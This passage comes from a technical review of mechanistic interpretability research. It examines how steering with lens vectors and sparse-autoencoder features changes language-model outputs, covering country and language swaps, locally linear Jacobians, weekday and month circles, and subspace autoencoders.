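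Doubling the size of the change raised the total to 101, or 53%. In most failures at normal strength, the model still gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the intended answer often appeared lower in the ranking. Swaps worked best where the original concept's lens vector was already strongly present in the activation, and that presence was weakest for number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for "two" or "three".

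The country results show that one internal direction can have a coherent role and still move the output in several directions. If each swap only raised the new answer's logit and lowered the old one's by the same amount, the effect on the capital question (up for "Beijing", down for "Paris") would be perpendicular to the effect on the continent question (up for "Asia", down for "Europe"). The real angle could differ, because the success rates depend only on the top answer and not on the whole logit effect.

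The prompt can also determine whether the swap has any effect. In another experiment, on eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens vector for a passage's language with the vector for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often in the continuation task as in the others.

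### Lens vectors are not SAE features

These experiments used lens vectors, not SAE features. Researchers compute one lens vector for each token in the vocabulary from the average Jacobian and the output matrix, whereas SAE training uses no information about effects on later layers. The country swap therefore doesn't show that an SAE feature for France would behave the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues also passed each SAE feature's decoder direction through the lens and checked whether the resulting scores were sharply peaked on a few tokens. They set aside features that mostly promote the word the model is about to produce. About 15% of the remaining features passed their threshold for peakedness at the layer with the largest share. One that passed is active on phrases such as "strictly positive", and its top tokens are forms of "limit". A feature for the first digit of a page range in a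 citation scored low, and its top tokens are unrelated to page numbers.

A sharp peak is a property of the average effect only. Like the lens vector, a feature could promote "China" on average and still produce "Beijing" in one prompt and "Asia" in another.

### How much the prompt decides

Under the lens, a feature's average effect is the main object and the prompt is a source of variation. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) gives a reason to think the prompt might instead largely determine the direction of the effect, whichever feature an experimenter uses.

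For a given prompt, Golden freezes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps and the nonlinear factors in the MLP blocks at the values they take on that prompt. This leaves a linear map from the input embeddings to the model's final vector. Golden calls this map the detached Jacobian. It reproduces the final vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision.

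A singular value decomposition breaks such a map into pairs of input and output directions, each with a gain, the factor by which the map amplifies the input direction. In several families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, a few pairs have much larger gains than the rest. Many of the output directions in these few pairs correspond to likely next tokens or related words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", these words include "most" and "one".

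If the Jacobian from an SAE's layer to the logits had the same form, different features would have similar effects in any one prompt. Suppose a prompt has two output directions, with gains of 10 and 1. One feature has components 0.6 and 0.8 along the matching input directions, and another has 0.8 and −0.6. The two features are perpendicular, but their effects are (6, 0.8) and (8, −0.6), which have a cosine of 0.98. In a prompt with a different dominant direction, the effects of both features would shift together.

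Golden's results don't establish this for SAE features, which the paper doesn't test. They cover the whole path from the input embeddings, and much of the detailed evidence comes from the Marin prompt. The effect of a feature in the middle of the model passes through fewer layers, so its Jacobian may have many more directions with a substantial gain. Freezing the attention weights also removes one of the main ways a push changes the output. The detached Jacobian has to reproduce the model's prediction, so its output directions are bound to have some connection to the likely next token.

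The country swaps count against the extreme version of this view, in which the prompt alone fixes the direction. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with another country, the model usually answered the capital question with the new country's capital. The question determined that the answer would be a capital, but which capital the model gave depended on the lens vector. If the prompt alone fixed the direction, every replacement would have had the same effect on the answer.

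### Comparing features with contexts

These results suggest a test for SAE features. An experimenter could steer with each of 50 features in each of 50 contexts, whether or not the feature is active there, and record all 2,500 logit effects.

The main comparison is between the average cosine for pairs of effects from the same feature in different contexts and the average for pairs from different features in the same context. The feature does more than the context to determine the direction if the first average is higher, and less if the second is higher. The cosines should ignore sign, since two features can push in opposite directions along the same line. Pairs that share neither the feature nor the context would provide a baseline.

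Both averages could be low even if the effects are perfectly predictable. To see why, suppose that the experimenter swaps China or Egypt into prompts about France, and that each swap raises the new answer's logit by 1 and lowers the old answer's by 1:

| Pair of effects | Example | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same country, different questions | Beijing up and Paris down; Asia up and Europe down | 0 |
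| Different countries, same question | Beijing up and Paris down; Cairo up and Paris down | 0.5 |
| Same country, same question in different words | Beijing up and Paris down, both times | 1 |

In this idealised case, the context influences the direction more than the country does, because every swap on the capital question lowers "Paris". But both are needed to determine the direction. The contexts should therefore include several wordings of each question. If a feature's effects align across wordings but not across questions, an experimenter can predict them from the question, even though they don't share a single direction.

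## Days of the week: when the represented concept has several dimensions

Later layers can turn a feature's one direction into many, but some concepts already have several dimensions at the layer where the SAE is applied. In Mistral 7B, an open model, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions to represent.

A feature for Monday need not move the output in several directions just because the days of the week are represented in several dimensions. The shape of a concept doesn't determine the shape of a feature's effect cloud.

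### Dimensions of the concept and dimensions of the effect

To find the dimension of a concept, a researcher collects activations for many of its values and counts the directions in which they vary. The dimension of a feature's effect, by contrast, is that of its effect cloud. All four combinations are possible:

| | The feature's effects share one direction | The feature's effects take several directions |
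|---|---|---|
| The concept has one dimension | The Arabic-script feature in the one-layer transformer, which promotes Arabic characters everywhere | A signal to copy a word, which promotes "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another |
| The concept has several dimensions | A feature for Monday in prompts that repeat the day, where it always promotes "Monday" | The same feature in prompts that add days to Monday, where it promotes "Wednesday" or "Thursday" |

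Only the Arabic feature is a real example; the others are possible cases. For the same reason, the low-dimensional effects that Hoang and colleagues found for some country features don't show how many dimensions Gemma uses to represent countries.

### When a concept really needs two dimensions

Two unrelated one-dimensional concepts also fill a plane when they occur together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that excludes such cases. They use "feature" for what is here called a concept, meaning a function that assigns each relevant input a point in d dimensions. A concept is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two sets, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

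- The sets are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The concept is a mixture, in which b is constant for some share of the inputs and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere. An example is a concept for dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed.

A concept is irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it in these ways. A full circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates depend on each other, since a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second. Any straight line also meets the circle in at most two points.

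Seven exact points on a circle would fail the strict definition of irreducibility, since a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and is 0 if some rotation makes them independent. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. The weekday circle in GPT-2 small has a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, so nearly half of its points fit in one narrow band. Typical groups of features still look more reducible on both measures.

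The circle in Mistral is also partly continuous. Phrases that place an event very early or very late in a day lie closer to the previous or next day, respectively.

### Finding circles among SAE features

An SAE with only two directions for a circle would need both to represent most points, but its training penalises active features. Engels and colleagues therefore expected it to learn many similar directions for one circle. They linked decoder directions with high cosine similarity and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also tried spectral clustering. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's features alone and examined the directions in which the results varied most.

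In GPT-2 small, this method found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 clusters on a score that combines the two indices. In Mistral 7B, it found circles for days and months. The circle usually appears in the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction reflects how strongly the concept is present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

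Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such concepts are rare or their method misses them.

### Moving Monday around the circle

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There are 49 weekday prompts, one for each combination of starting day and duration, and 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had a higher logit than all the other days or months.

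| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do this arithmetic with them. Finding a circle in a model doesn't show what the model does with it.

In Mistral and Llama, they changed the starting day inside the model as follows:

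1. Reduce the activations at the starting day's token to their five main directions of variation, and fit a linear map that places the days in order on a circle.
2. Choose a different starting day and move the activation to that day's position on the circle.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that other traces of the original day can't supply the answer.
4. Run the remaining layers and subtract the new answer's logit from the original answer's logit.

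In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the token's whole activation with the activation from a prompt naming the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

They then repeated the test in Mistral with a circle fitted in the plane found from the SAE cluster. At layer 8, this put the original answer's logit 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the circle fitted directly to the activations. When they used both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle still put the new answer 2.32 ahead, while the circle fitted directly to the activations had almost no effect. Moving the activation within the SAE plane therefore changes the answer, which a plot of the plane could not show.

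As with the country swaps in Claude, one internal change can have effects in many directions. Moving from Monday to Tuesday is the same step on the circle for every duration in the prompt. If the answer is two days later, the step should raise the logit for "Thursday" and lower the one for "Wednesday". If it is three days later, the step should raise "Friday" and lower "Thursday". If only these logits changed, and by equal amounts, the two effects would have a cosine of −0.5. Across the seven durations, the effects would span six dimensions with a participation ratio of 4.7, although the circle has only two dimensions and the step follows a single line.

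These figures describe an idealised case because Engels and colleagues report the difference between two logits, not the whole logit effect. Their experiment also doesn't show what any single SAE feature does, because they set a position in a plane that a cluster of features helps to define and never removed or amplified one feature from the cluster. They question whether individual SAE features are the right units for explaining a model if some concepts have several dimensions.

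### Why an SAE splits a circle into many features

Suppose an SAE must reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1 with only one feature active at a time and an error below 0.1. Each feature can then represent points within 5.7 degrees of its direction, so covering the circle takes 32 features. Halving the permitted error raises the number to 63. If two features can be active together, four features with directions spaced 90 degrees apart can represent every point exactly.

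In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result. Let d be the concept's dimension, k the number of features that may be active for it at once, t the length of its vector and ε the largest permitted error. If k is smaller than d and the concept fills at least a small region of its space, the number of directions N satisfies

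N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where C doesn't depend on the error. For fixed k, the exponent grows in proportion to d, which is the sense in which the required number grows exponentially with the concept's dimension. With one active feature, halving the error doubles the bound for a two-dimensional concept and multiplies it by 512 for a ten-dimensional one.

But the bound disappears once k reaches d. The weekday circle has only two or three dimensions, and SAEs usually allow dozens of active features at each position, although all the concepts present there have to share them. So the bound alone doesn't explain why an SAE would split the days of the week.

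A second result from Dalili and Mahdavi applies even when enough features may be active. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. To represent a point halfway between two perpendicular directions, an SAE needs a strength of 0.707 on each, which adds up to 1.41. With a third direction aimed at that point, it needs a strength of only 1. The third direction lies in the same plane as the first two, so it doesn't expand what the SAE can represent, but it reduces the penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such directions lowers the best achievable loss when the concept is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too strong. They note that the proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

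The amount of splitting varies a lot in practice. In artificial data with known concepts, reducing the number of active features in a TopK SAE from 64 to 32 raised the number of features that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional concept from 32 to 647. The share of the concept's variance that the SAE explained fell from 93% to 47%. About eight features accounted for most of a four-dimensional concept in both cases. In published SAEs for Mistral and GPT-2, when similar decoder directions were grouped into clusters, the median ratios of cluster size to the number of dimensions the cluster mostly occupies were only 1.7 and 2.2. Splitting in these SAEs is therefore far milder than the bound might suggest.

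### An autoencoder with subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi propose an alternative, SASA, that uses groups of directions instead of single directions. In their main GPT-2 version, each group has six directions and 20 groups are active at each position. The limit is on the number of active groups, so a group counts once whether it uses one direction or all six. An additional penalty shrinks directions that a group doesn't need.

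In Mistral, 12 features of a standard SAE each dominate some part of the month circle, whereas two SASA groups do. In GPT-2, the groups also preserve more information about which weekday, colour or country is present. A classifier using six decoder directions identified the right one 86% of the time with SASA and 69% with the best standard SAE. However, SASA reconstructs activations slightly less well, and short descriptions predict a group's activity less accurately than a single feature's.

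To test the groups' effects, they used prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the first "Monday", they removed the part of Mistral's layer 8 activation that lies in the weekday group's eight-dimensional subspace. In a separate test, they replaced the day with an unrelated noun and added the group's average contribution for weekday names. They repeated the tests with month names, and ran controls with other groups and random directions. The table gives the total next-token probability of all month names or all weekday names.

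| Prompt and intervention | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Name present, no change | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Name present, group's subspace removed | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Name present, most damaging control | 84.7% | 88.1% |
| Noun instead of name, no change | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Noun instead of name, twice the group's vector added | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Noun instead of name, strongest control at the same size | 7.2% | 11.3% |

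The groups clearly matter for producing this kind of word. But the total would be the same if the added vector promoted "Monday" in one prompt and "Friday" in another, so it can't show whether the effects share a direction. The added vector is also an average over all the names, so their positions around the circle should largely cancel, leaving the direction the names have in common. The steering test therefore shows that a general weekday direction promotes weekdays, but it provides little evidence about the circle.

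### Sharing a curve or dividing it into patches

An SAE could represent a circle with a few features that are active together for every day, or with separate features for different days. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the first arrangement capture and the second tiling. (A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or a helix.) Tiling has two forms, shattering and dilution. In shattering, the parts of the shape that different features cover hardly overlap, so different features are active for different values. In dilution, many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

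They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of features was well above the concept's dimension, so they conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime. For days of the week, different features dominate in the regions around different days. For years, some features activate on years that share a last digit, while others carry information about the decade.

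In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, patterns of joint activity showed which features belonged together, but the cosine between decoder directions did not. Clusters like those of Engels and colleagues may therefore miss part of a concept. Different SAEs also divide the same curve into different features, although each SAE's features together give very similar coordinates along it. The effect of one weekday feature may therefore depend on which SAE the experimenter uses.

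### Would a patch have a steadier effect?

A feature that covers only Monday has fewer values to pass on than a group that covers the whole week, so one might expect its effects to vary less. This depends on the task. Suppose that removing either one lowers the correct answer's logit by a fixed amount and changes nothing else. With all days and durations equally common, the participation ratios would be:

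| Prompts | Feature active only for Monday | Group active for all seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the day | 1 | 7 |
| Add between one and seven days | 7 | 7 |

When the day alone determines the answer, a narrow feature has a more consistent effect than the group of features. When the answer also depends on a number in the prompt, the narrow feature's effects vary as much as the group's. The group also differs from a single feature where the SAE is applied, because removing the group subtracts a different vector for each day.

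When patches overlap, removing one feature can also move the activation towards a different day. Suppose Monday is the point (1, 0) on a circle, and the SAE reconstructs it from two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 0.625. Removing the first leaves (0.5, −0.375), which is shorter and has turned by 37 degrees. Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so the activation is now closer to a neighbouring day than to Monday. Engels and colleagues placed activations at many points inside and outside Mistral's circle and concluded that the angle encodes the day. Removing the feature might therefore make the model answer as if the prompt had named the neighbouring day, rather than remove the information about the day.

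The same subtraction would turn the activation the opposite way for a day on the other side of the removed feature. A feature for an overlapping patch could then push the answer towards earlier days in some prompts and later days in others. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that changing one feature pushes the activation off the curve, and suggest this is one reason steering with single features is often unreliable. Their own steering experiments move between the average activations for different values of a concept, so they don't test steering with single features.

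Ablating a feature leaves its neighbours' strengths unchanged, and the neighbours can still represent enough of the concept for the model to answer correctly. Later layers may also compensate for part of the loss, as in the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda studied.

No published study appears to have compared the effects of a feature for one part of a concept with those of the whole concept, or measured how much neighbouring features compensate when it is removed. Hoang and colleagues believe theirs is the first study of the geometry of SAE features' effects on the output, and their tasks don't include days or months. Layer 8 of Mistral would be a good place to start, since an SAE with a known weekday cluster already exists there. An experimenter could remove each weekday feature alone, then in pairs, then all together, in prompts that repeat the day and in prompts that add to it. If two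 neighbouring features compensate for each other's removal, removing both should lower the correct answer's logit by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone.
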